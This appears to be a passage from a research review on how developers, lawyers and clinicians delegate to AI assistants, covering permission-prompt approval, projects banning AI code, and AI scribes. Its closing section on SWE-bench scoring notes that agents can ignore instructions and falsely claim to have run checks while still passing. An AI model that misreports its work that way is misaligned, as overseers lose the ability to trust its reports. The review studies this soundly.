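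The 2.1% could also be too low. Respondents could mark an activity as not applicable, and the analysis excluded those answers. Someone who never uses an agent for security work might have chosen that option instead of a 1.

Task type looks more important in *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), by Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, in which 448 Microsoft developers wrote about where they wanted AI and what they did not want it to handle. The researchers used three AI models to sort 1,535 answers about particular tasks into five levels of autonomy, and people who checked a sample largely agreed with the results. About 74% of the answers were at or below the middle level, where AI does the work but a developer must approve it before it takes effect.

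Developers' odds of accepting more AI autonomy were about a third as high for mentoring, communication, learning and similar work as for writing and fixing code. One developer wrote, "Mentoring and onboarding shouldn't be done by an AI." Compared with writing and fixing code, the odds were 0.42 times as high for design and planning, and 1.67 times as high for testing, review and security.

Differences between developers were large here as well. Task type, the developer's view of the task, experience and personality together explained 7% of the variation. Adding each developer's general tendency to accept more or less autonomy raised this to 49%. The two studies therefore agree more than they seem to, since tasks differ on average but less than developers do.

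Where the averages differ, the reason may be that the studies grouped tasks differently. Respondents to Wu and colleagues' survey gave AI little autonomy over security, but Choudhuri and colleagues grouped security with testing. Developers also seem to divide up tasks like security. Choudhuri and colleagues' respondents were happy to let AI scan for security problems but less willing to let it judge whether a change was safe to accept.

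Choudhuri and colleagues deliberately set trust aside and studied what developers thought AI should do, rather than what they believed it could do. Developers who felt more accountable for a task were less likely to let AI produce the work, even if they could approve it. Those who identified with a task were less likely to let AI make decisions without approval, and one wanted to keep writing code because "I enjoy coding and the challenges of solving problems in programming". Heavy demands were associated with greater willingness to let AI make such decisions. The associations were modest, but they describe reasons for refusing that would remain even if the assistant improved greatly.

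The Microsoft answers probably date from July 2025. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), from the same research group, describes a survey of 860 Microsoft developers that month, and Choudhuri and colleagues had the same number of responses before they dropped 412 without substantial written answers. Agents have improved a great deal since then. The Microsoft developers also described what they would accept, while Wu and colleagues asked about the autonomy developers actually gave.

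### What would make developers delegate more?

Wu and colleagues asked people what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 written answers into four overlapping groups. Reliability came up in 66% of the answers. In 35%, people wanted agents to show what they do and why, and in 34%, they wanted agents to be bounded by permissions and other limits. Reversibility, meaning that users can undo mistakes or contain the damage, came up in 19%. At least one of observability, limits and reversibility came up in 59% of the answers.

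Work is easier to delegate to a more reliable agent because it makes fewer errors. Limits and an undo button also help by reducing the damage from each error, and a clear record of the agent's actions helps by making checking faster. A company could therefore make an agent easier to delegate to without reducing its error rate.

These answers depend partly on the question. The survey also asked for the one thing people would fix or add. Among the 90 who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when asked for a single improvement. The share mentioning reliability hardly changed, at 64% and 61%. Nobody tested whether people given these features would delegate more, although Dietvorst and colleagues' participants relied more on a forecasting model when they could adjust its predictions.

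Developers can also delegate a task but ask the agent to stop at certain points. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted it to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. Developers' preferences partly matched the problems that had made them step in. Of those who had intervened when an agent changed more than they requested, 59% wanted it to check in when it departed from the plan, compared with 34% of the others. Developers may have learned from failures, but they answered both questions at the same time, so the survey can't show which came first. It also found no such link for risky commands.

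### Projects that ban AI contributions

Groups can refuse AI work too. Open-source software projects publish their code and let outsiders propose changes, called pull requests. Each project's maintainers decide which ones to accept, and some now reject any that contain AI-generated code.

Bans on AI in code are uncommon. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, looked for AI policies in the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and added policies from 36 well-known projects and organisations. Of the 281 policies, 83.3% permitted or encouraged AI in code and 14.9% (42) forbade it. Permission usually came with conditions, and two thirds of the policies required substantial human involvement, such as understanding and testing the code.

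Many projects were stricter about conversation than about code. 27.8% of the policies banned AI-written comments and discussions, and only 13.9% permitted them. Microsoft's developers likewise wanted to keep work that involves dealing with other people.

In *You can contribute if you*, Robles and German (2026) studied why projects ban AI. They combined an earlier set of policies from popular projects with a list compiled by volunteers, and found 42 projects that prohibited AI, most of which gave several reasons.

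| Reason for the ban | Projects, out of 42 | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers' workload | 34 | AI makes code cheap to submit but not to review |
| Code quality | 33 | Plausible code hides faults |
| Copyright | 24 | Output may copy protected code |
| Certifying authorship | 15 | Contributors can't vouch for the code's origin |
| Community trust | 15 | Reviewers want to deal with a person who understands the code |
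| Learning | 14 | Contributors don't develop the skills to become maintainers |
| Ethics | 8 | AI companies exploit workers and creators, and use too much energy |
| Security | 3 | Subtle vulnerabilities get through review |

Only the concerns about code quality and security are directly about whether the AI does good work. Copyright and ethical objections would still apply to flawless code, which would also still take time to review.

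Much of the distrust concerns the contributor. Servo, a web engine, bans AI content partly because the tools produce "plausible-looking code that the contributor does not understand" (policy quoted in Willison, 2025). Writing a working change used to take effort, so maintainers could treat it as a sign that the author was serious. Robles and German argue that AI weakens this sign. They also found five projects, including the terminal program Ghostty, that let trusted maintainers use AI under looser rules than outsiders.

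Reviewers also teach. Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) explains that the game engine Godot had too few reviewers even before AI made the shortage worse. Reviewers put up with tedious work because they may be training a future maintainer, and they find it demoralising when their feedback is "just being absorbed by a machine". LLVM, a set of tools for building programming languages, allows AI but reserves its easiest tasks for newcomers working without it. Like the developers who work without AI to practise a skill, these projects want people to learn from the work.

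A ban on AI code doesn't guarantee that a project contains none, since maintainers can't always recognise it. Agents also rarely refuse to contribute, even when shown a ban.

### Bans that changed

The emulator QEMU planned from the start to revisit its ban on AI-generated contributions. In *docs*, the patch that set out the policy, Berrangé argued that contributors could not credibly certify their right to submit AI-generated code while its licensing was unsettled. He recommended that the project "start strict and safe, then relax". In May 2026, *docs/devel* (Bonzini, 2026) proposed relaxing the ban, citing better tools. Linuxiac's *QEMU May Relax Its Ban on AI-Generated Contributions* reports that the proposal covered tests, documentation, mechanical changes and small bug fixes. Mistakes in such work are often easier to spot or less damaging than mistakes in a large new feature.

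Other projects have gone further. Hora and colleagues found that NetBox, which helps companies keep track of their networks, removed its ban and added instructions for coding agents. Libreboot, which makes free start-up software for computers, replaced its total ban in November 2026 with a policy that aims to reduce AI code but allows exceptions, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026). The operating system Debian decided to allow AI contributions after a vote that split its community. In *Debian AI Vote has Divided the Community*, Prakash (2026) expects other projects to allow them too.

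But some projects have kept their restrictions on AI or made them stricter. Servo's steering committee considered allowing AI code completion and decided against it, according to The Libre News' *Should FOSS allow AI contributions?* The search engine Meilisearch appears to have tightened its rules. Hora and colleagues quote a policy that only required contributors to disclose AI use, but by November 2026 Open Source Says No, a website that tracks bans, was quoting one that rejects AI content in all external contributions. In autumn 2026, nyalldawson proposed a strict ban for the mapping program QGIS in *Add QEP428*.

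It is unclear whether projects are becoming more willing to accept AI code. The share of policies that allow it was 78% in an earlier study by Hora and Robbes and 83.3% in the later one, but the later study covered more projects and searched more kinds of files. Researchers would need to follow the same projects over time to measure a change. Hora and colleagues did this for 92 policy files, and about half had changed. Only 31 of the recorded changes came with a clear explanation, and three of those were meant to restrict the use of AI.

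## Do users act as cautiously as they say they do?

Much of the evidence about how developers check and delegate work comes from their own accounts, and they may describe themselves as more careful than they are. Permission prompts are a good place to check for this, because researchers have asked developers how they handle them and Anthropic has recorded what its users do.

### What developers say about approving actions

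In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then ran a survey. Of the 107 people who answered its questions about permissions, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Another 20.6% said they approved requests by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the agent kept asking for similar ones.

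How carefully developers review an agent's code is a poor guide to how carefully they review its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of careful code reviewers often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reading the finished code won't reveal that the agent opened a file of passwords or deleted data elsewhere, though some developers may expect a later code review to protect them.

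People were somewhat more careful with riskier actions. In the same survey, 36% often let an agent use the internet or outside tools without looking closely, while 21% often let it read secrets or other sensitive files that way.

Respondents who knew about the dangers were more likely to approve agents' actions without close review. Of the 147 who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often did so for some type of action, compared with 43% of the 46 who reported no such awareness.

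This association doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless. Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and face more approval requests. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had joined the survey. The odds of approving without close review were still 2.76 times as high among those aware of incidents, compared with about three times before the adjustment. But the survey didn't measure how many requests each person received. Carelessness may also come first, since some people may know about an incident because they caused it by approving carelessly.

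Wu and colleagues' results compare two self-reports, so they don't directly show a gap between what people say and what they do. Still, respondents have more reason to exaggerate their caution than their carelessness, so the true share of approvals they gave without reading may be higher than they admitted.

### What a 97% approval rate means

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many developers say they read requests carefully, and this could be true despite the high approval rate, because careful readers would also approve nearly every request if most were harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

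A user's approval rate alone doesn't show how cautious they are. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten of them are dangerous. A user who reads every request and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99%. A careless user who refuses 3% at random approves only 97%, but lets through nine or ten of the dangerous ones. To measure caution, researchers need to know which requests deserved a refusal and whether the user refused them.

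Users may also discard the result of an action they approved. Tang and colleagues cite an analysis of 6,000 logged sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code remained in the final saved versions.

Future approval figures will be harder to interpret because Anthropic has changed Claude Code's default mode. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in "auto mode" unless the user or their team has set a different default. In this mode, an automated check decides which actions can go ahead, so users may stop approving actions by hand without having made any decision about trust.

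### From approving each step to stepping in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

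Anthropic's explanation is that users supervise differently as they gain experience. A new user who approves each action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. This fits Wu and colleagues' survey, in which 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

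A change in supervision probably can't explain the whole rise in interruptions, though. The overall rate rose from 5% to 9% of turns as automatic approval went from 20% to 40% of sessions. If the rate depended only on whether a session had automatic approval, and both kinds of session had the same number of turns, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in sessions with automatic approval and only 1% in the others to produce that rise. Such a wide gap seems unlikely. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks that need more input from them.

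Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. Whether this is careless depends on how often the agent goes wrong. Suppose users interrupt 9% of turns. If those are exactly the turns that go wrong, their supervision is perfect. If 30% of turns go wrong, they fail to interrupt at least 70% of the bad ones.

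### Habit, settings or departures?

The rise in automatic approval could also come from habituation, which means paying less attention to a signal because it recurs. A user who has stopped reading permission prompts loses little by switching them off. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that having to click something every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". The researchers warn that companies shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence of what the user wants, because it may reflect fatigue or a deadline.

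Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the increase may come from users who wanted automatic approval from the start but took time to discover the setting.

Automatic approval may also become more common because distrustful users leave. Suppose 100 people use an agent equally often, 20 of whom always use automatic approval and 80 of whom never do. If 50 of the 80 lose trust and quit, automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, even though none of the remaining users have changed their habits. The users with 750 sessions were unusual, because Anthropic's data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who had reached 750 sessions when it published the results in February had averaged about five a day.

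Anthropic says the gradual increase suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but it measured users' behavior, not their attitudes. It could rule out users leaving as an explanation by taking only those who reached 750 sessions and looking at how they behaved in their first 50. To separate trust from habituation, it would also have to ask them what they expected from the agent.

### Reviewers who comment less

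*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by coding agents, mostly in 2025. Between the earlier and later parts of each person's reviewing period, the share of reviews that approved the code rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Because the study compared each person's later reviews with their own earlier ones, people leaving the group can't explain the change.

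Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers who had good reason to trust the code more would still inspect it just as thoroughly. But comments are an imperfect measure of inspection. If the agents' code improved, reviewers would approve more of it and find less to comment on, even if they read every line. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers did not measure code quality directly.

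A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents. But the two are hard to separate, because every reviewer gains experience over time. Human-written pull requests in the same projects are a more helpful comparison. Approval of these fell during the first half of 2025, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

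Reviewers may also have spent less time on each change because of a growing backlog, whatever they thought of the agents. The median time between a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

Even in the last tenth of their reviews, people approved agents' code 42% of the time, compared with 97% for permission prompts. This is consistent with developers treating code more cautiously than actions, although many of these reviewers were judging work from an agent that someone else had run.

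### When recorded behaviour looks more careful

People don't always overstate their caution. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to record how 32 practitioners reviewed four short files. The researchers labelled some passages as AI-written, although people had written all the code. Each passage had the label for only some participants, so differences in the code could not explain the results.

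Participants spent more time looking at labelled code, up to 60% more for more complex passages. Their eyes did not move across it in shorter steps, which would have suggested more detailed reading. In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria.

Those 20 may have been right, because someone can apply the same standards and still take longer to decide. The extra time may not have improved the reviews, since the researchers didn't count how many faults people found. Participants also knew a device was tracking their eyes, which may have made them more careful than usual.

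Logs and surveys can also appear to disagree because they measure different things. In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two years of records from JetBrains' code editors with a survey of 62 developers who had used AI for coding. Half of the respondents said AI had not changed how often they edited their code. In the records, monthly deletions per person rose by an average of 102 each month among 400 AI users, but by about eight among 400 non-users.

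The records came from a separate sample, so they don't show that the survey respondents misjudged their own habits. AI users' typing also increased much faster, which gave them more to delete. And a count of deletions doesn't distinguish rejecting an AI's code from correcting a typing error.

### Why people misjudge their own work

In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI increased the developers' working time by 19%, although they believed it had cut it by 20%.

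Before starting, the developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. Afterward, they still believed it had shortened them by 20%, but the tasks had actually taken 19% longer with AI than without it.

The tools are long out of date, but the misjudgement still matters for research on habits. Blind trust in the AI's code doesn't explain the misjudgement, since the developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

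The accurate result also came partly from self-reports, because the developers recorded their own working time, with screen recordings as a check. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of 0.64 between forecast and actual times for tasks done with AI. But they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. Becker and colleagues could estimate the difference AI made because they had randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without it.

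A developer who says "I check more than I used to" is also comparing from memory. They may remember the previous day's checks well but only vaguely remember how they worked a year earlier, when the assistant and their tasks were different. Developers can therefore answer honestly and describe single tasks accurately, but still misjudge how their habits have changed.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the first trial (range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (range 15% less to 9% more). Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out a slowdown.

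METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to risk working without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people.

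The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so the experiment probably underestimated the time saved. Anthropic's figures for experienced users may err in the opposite direction because they exclude people who lost trust in Claude Code and stopped using it. The refusals show how strongly some developers relied on AI, but not how much they trusted it.

### Which claims need logs?

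The evidence needed depends on the claim.

| Claim about users | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| They approve most requests | Logs |
| They check less than they used to | Logs that follow the same people |
| They refuse dangerous requests | Logs with an independent judgement of each request, or an experiment with planted dangers |
| They skip checks because they are tired, rushed or confident | Interviews and surveys |
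| They would never let an agent see certain data | Surveys for the intention, logs for whether they keep to it |
| A checking habit saves time | An experiment that assigns the habit at random |

Surveys are enough to show that a habit exists and what people think it is for. They can also reveal habits that leave no record. A log may show that a user approved a command after four seconds, but not whether they read it, recognised it from the day before or clicked without looking.

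In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. This is good evidence of where people want to draw the line, but much weaker evidence of how often they actually refuse, particularly because refusing sounds more responsible. Some may still approve such a request in a hurry or without noticing what the file contains.

Logs alone can't show that lost trust caused a habit. To show that, researchers would also have to regularly ask the same users how reliable they expect the agent to be, and see whether users check its work more often after those expectations fall.

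## Do people in other occupations adapt in the same way?

Office workers, lawyers and clinicians share some of the developers' habits, but there is even less evidence that lost trust caused those habits in these groups. Many people outside software also can't test an AI's work by running it. A lawyer has to look up each case that a draft cites, and a doctor has to compare a draft note with what they remember of the appointment.

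### Office workers

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and said they had thought critically in 59% of them. Critical thinking could include setting goals or rewriting a prompt, but many people described checking the output. 125 people compared it with clear criteria, such as a client's requirements, and 114 compared it with outside sources. A nurse checked a pamphlet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines.

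Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the AI could do each task. Each extra point roughly halved the odds of critical thinking, after adjustment for other factors. Someone with a 60% chance of thinking critically would have a 43% chance if they were one point more confident in the AI. The odds rose with participants' confidence in themselves, by a factor of 1.3 for each extra point of confidence in doing the task and almost 1.4 for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the AI's output.

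People's general trust in generative AI made no detectable difference once the researchers accounted for confidence in the particular task. A writer may trust ChatGPT to correct grammar but still check every date it gives.

This pattern fits the idea that people check more after losing trust, but the survey didn't follow anyone over time. Checking could also lower confidence, because people who check more find more mistakes. The researchers gave participants examples of critical thinking beforehand, which may have led them to report more of it. About 18% of participants worked in computing or mathematics, so their occupations partly overlapped with those in the surveys of developers.

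Some people skipped checks for reasons other than trust. In their answers, 44 people mentioned a lack of time, and 58 described difficulty inspecting the AI's responses, for instance because they didn't know the subject. A sales representative with a daily quota said they "don't have much room to ponder over the result". Someone who wrote marketing campaigns left the checking to another part of the team.

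Many participants also found it difficult to correct the assistant. One got negative feedback on a document that ChatGPT had helped her write, but didn't know how she could have improved it. Users can only repeat an instruction or add a safeguard if they can say what went wrong.

### Lawyers

Some lawyers have filed documents citing court cases that language models invented. One of the first widely reported examples was *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Willison (2025) recalls expecting the story to "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake.

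Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly false citations. The table combines totals from The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) and a blog post by the software vendor Vaquill.

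| Date | Cases in the database | New cases per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 | – |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | about 3 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | about 5 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | about 5 |

Known cases have not become rarer, although the database grew no faster in summer 2026 than in the months before. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 76 confirmed or suspected cases by September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026).

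These totals can't show whether a typical lawyer has become more careful. If three times as many filings involve AI and the share with invented citations halves, the number of bad filings still rises by 50%. Judges and opposing lawyers may also be catching more of them. The database covers any party to a case, not only lawyers, and a decision can come long after the filing.

Courts have responded with penalties and new rules. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge imposed a sanction that ended the case, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Amir's *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (2026) reports that another judge removed lawyers from a case in June 2026 after finding that both sides had used AI. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*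 (2026) mentions a court rule change requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

Confirming that a case exists is easier than confirming what it says. Charlotin has built an automated reference checker, but a lawyer still has to read the case to know whether the AI described it correctly. Lawyers who switch to specialist software still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering.

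Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that his filing contained nonexistent quotations from real cases. He submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees and had an AI policy, but a policy, like a line in a rules file, only works if someone follows it.

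Court records contain little evidence of how most lawyers adapt, because lawyers who check every citation or refuse to use AI don't appear in them. They also don't show whether the lawyers who were caught lost trust in the AI or changed how they work.

### Clinicians

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which record an appointment and draft the clinical note. The doctor then edits the draft and signs it.

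In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) studied 31 doctors who volunteered to try an AI scribe in July and August 2024. The doctors assessed 356 drafts of their own notes. They found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%, and rated 5.3% as containing an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

Doctors left 14.9% of 960 notes unchanged, according to the software vendor's editing records. Leaving a draft unchanged isn't necessarily careless, because 68% of the assessed drafts received the top quality score. The average share of words that a doctor changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

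When clinicians edit AI-drafted notes, they mostly change medical content. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes by 73 clinicians. The edits changed information about tests, procedures or orders in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30% and medication in 27%. The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it can't show how often they accept a draft unchanged.

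*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the same health system about why they make these changes. Some were correcting errors, such as a draft that gave a patient their spouse's transplant history. Others were protecting themselves legally. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the diagnosis turned out differently. A clinician might make that edit even if the AI had recorded the conversation perfectly, so the amount of editing is a poor measure of distrust.

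Clinicians have also developed habits similar to the developers' extra instructions. When a patient points to a rash, some clinicians say aloud which arm it is on so that the AI scribe can record it. Others summarise the plan at the end of the appointment. These habits aren't always redundant constraints, because they can give the AI information it would otherwise lack, but a summary that repeats what the doctor has already said is closer to one. The researchers warn that speaking for the AI's benefit could confuse patients if doctors use more medical jargon.

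### How often do errors get past clinicians?

Even the number of errors in the drafts is hard to establish. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three scribes already in use and found verified failures in 28% to 97% of notes, depending on the standard. A clinician would have to decide what counts as an error before judging how much trust a scribe deserves.

Reviewing a draft helps. *For the record*, a review of research on voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% in notes made by speech recognition. But that software types what someone says, while an AI scribe leaves some of it out, and omissions are harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong.

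In an experiment reported in *CARE* (2026), three clinicians compared AI summaries with the original documents. They found 50.4% of the important omissions without assistance. With software that flagged possible omissions, the figure was 79.0%, but this counts every omission the software flagged, even if the clinician didn't highlight it. The clinicians' own detection improved by 9.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

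Plausible errors are more likely to go uncorrected than obvious ones. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes an obvious error, in which a Dutch AI scribe turned the drug name nebivolol into a phrase meaning "patient reports no fun". In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described procedures that nobody had performed. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in, but one error is too few to estimate the effect of experience.

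Studies of diagnostic advice provide stronger evidence, because researchers can plant mistakes and see whether doctors reject them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. DecenTrialz's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* lists 44 participants. All had been trained to use and evaluate AI and were free to ignore its advice. According to a newsletter by Patel, doctors scored 84.9% on six cases when all the advice was sound and 73.3% when it was wrong in three of them. If the whole difference came from those three cases, bad advice lowered accuracy on them by about 23 percentage points.

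In an earlier experiment, experience reduced the harm from wrong suggestions but didn't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers deliberately built up trust before introducing errors, so the results show the danger of misplaced trust rather than how doctors adapt after discovering a mistake.

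### Which work do clinicians keep?

Many clinicians refuse part of the AI's help. In the interviews, some used only the note sections they considered reliable. A psychiatry clinician called the drafts of the assessment and plan "severely lacking" because the work involves inferring what patients mean as well as recording what they say. These clinicians divide the work by function, like developers who let an agent write code but not plan a system.

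Low use of an AI assistant is hard to interpret. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports that about half of 329 emergency clinicians used an AI scribe, which produced roughly 8% of all their notes between May 2024 and June 2025. The others may have distrusted it, or found that it didn't suit emergency work.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used AI-drafted replies to patients at an overall rate of 19.4%. But the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered, so staff often ignored drafts for reasons unrelated to quality. Use rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the AI, which suggests that quality also affected use.

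Checking AI drafts can also use up the time they save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots edited nearly all the drafts they sent. Time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt that the drafts had reduced their burden. In Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), the researcher Preum warns against making doctors clean up after AI.

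### Cost, blame and the freedom to refuse

People in some occupations may check an assistant's work more than others do because of how much time and effort checking takes, who gets blamed for a mistake, and whether their employer lets them refuse to use the assistant.

| Occupation | Cost of a check | Who bears the blame | Freedom to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | Depends on the task and the worker's knowledge | Varies, and colleagues may do the checking | Not measured in the survey |
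| Lawyers | Low for whether a case exists, higher for what it says | Mainly the lawyers responsible for the filing | Not shown in court records |
| Clinicians | About 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note in simulations | The clinician who signs | Optional in Taylor and colleagues' pilot |

People don't always check AI output, even when checking takes little time. A lawyer can look up a citation quickly, but courts have still found false ones in more than 2,000 cases. For clinicians, the time adds up. *For the record* cites 4.5 minutes per draft, and at that rate a doctor with 20 appointments would spend an hour and a half a day editing. Office workers said AI made evaluating and quality-checking easier in 55% of the tasks they rated for this and harder in 16%, but some may have found it easier because they did less of it.

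Fear of blame motivates people. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 116 of the 319 participants mentioned avoiding bad outcomes as a reason for thinking critically, including a pharmacist who feared suspension. But lawyers and clinicians still miss errors, even though they are accountable for their work. The person responsible also isn't always the one best placed to check. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules. One took responsibility even though he said he had received the filing at the last minute, and the judge fined only the other two.

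Official guidance gives clinicians a similar responsibility. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of guidance on AI scribes, found that regulators rely on the clinician's check as the main protection against errors, and that the guidance documents differ on what the check should detect.

The evidence on refusal is the thinnest. When Taylor and colleagues let doctors choose how often to use the scribe, one created 10 notes with it and another created 809. That shows how much voluntary use can vary, but not what the reluctant doctors would have done if their employer had required them to use it. They might have checked every draft closely, or signed drafts they didn't trust because they had no time to rewrite them.

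The occupations also differ in all three conditions at once, and the studies measure different things: self-reported thinking, known court cases and edits to notes. The studies therefore can't show which occupation checks most carefully or which condition matters most. A hospital could test the effect of being able to refuse the scribe by randomly making it optional for some clinicians and compulsory for others, then counting the errors left in their signed notes.

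## Which failures do users correct that benchmarks miss?

Many of the corrections developers give coding agents are for disobeying instructions or making false reports, which a typical coding benchmark doesn't record. Some developers share session logs containing these written corrections, but lawyers and clinicians rarely publish what they told an assistant when it went wrong.

### How a coding benchmark works

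Many coding benchmarks follow the format of SWE-bench, a set of tasks released in 2023. Each task starts from a problem that the developers of an open-source project have already solved, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains. The agent receives the original problem description and the code from before the fix. It has to change the code without seeing the tests that determine whether it succeeded, and it has no user to ask questions.

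Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UserSWE*, write the rule for success as a formula. Let *b* be the original code, *g* the agent's change, and *b* ⊕ *g* the code after the change. One set of hidden tests, *F*, fails on the original code and passes once the problem is fixed. A second set, *P*, passes both before and after a correct fix, so a failure there means that the agent broke something. The agent solves the task if

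*t*(*b* ⊕ *g*) = 1 for every test *t* in *F* and *P*,

where 1 means that the test passes. The benchmark score is the share of tasks the agent solves.

This formula depends only on the final code. An agent could break the developer's instructions, add unwanted features and claim to have run checks it never ran, and still be counted as solving the task if the code passed. The score also leaves out how many messages a real developer would have needed to get that code. Only a few benchmarks, such as OctoBench, score whether agents follow instructions.

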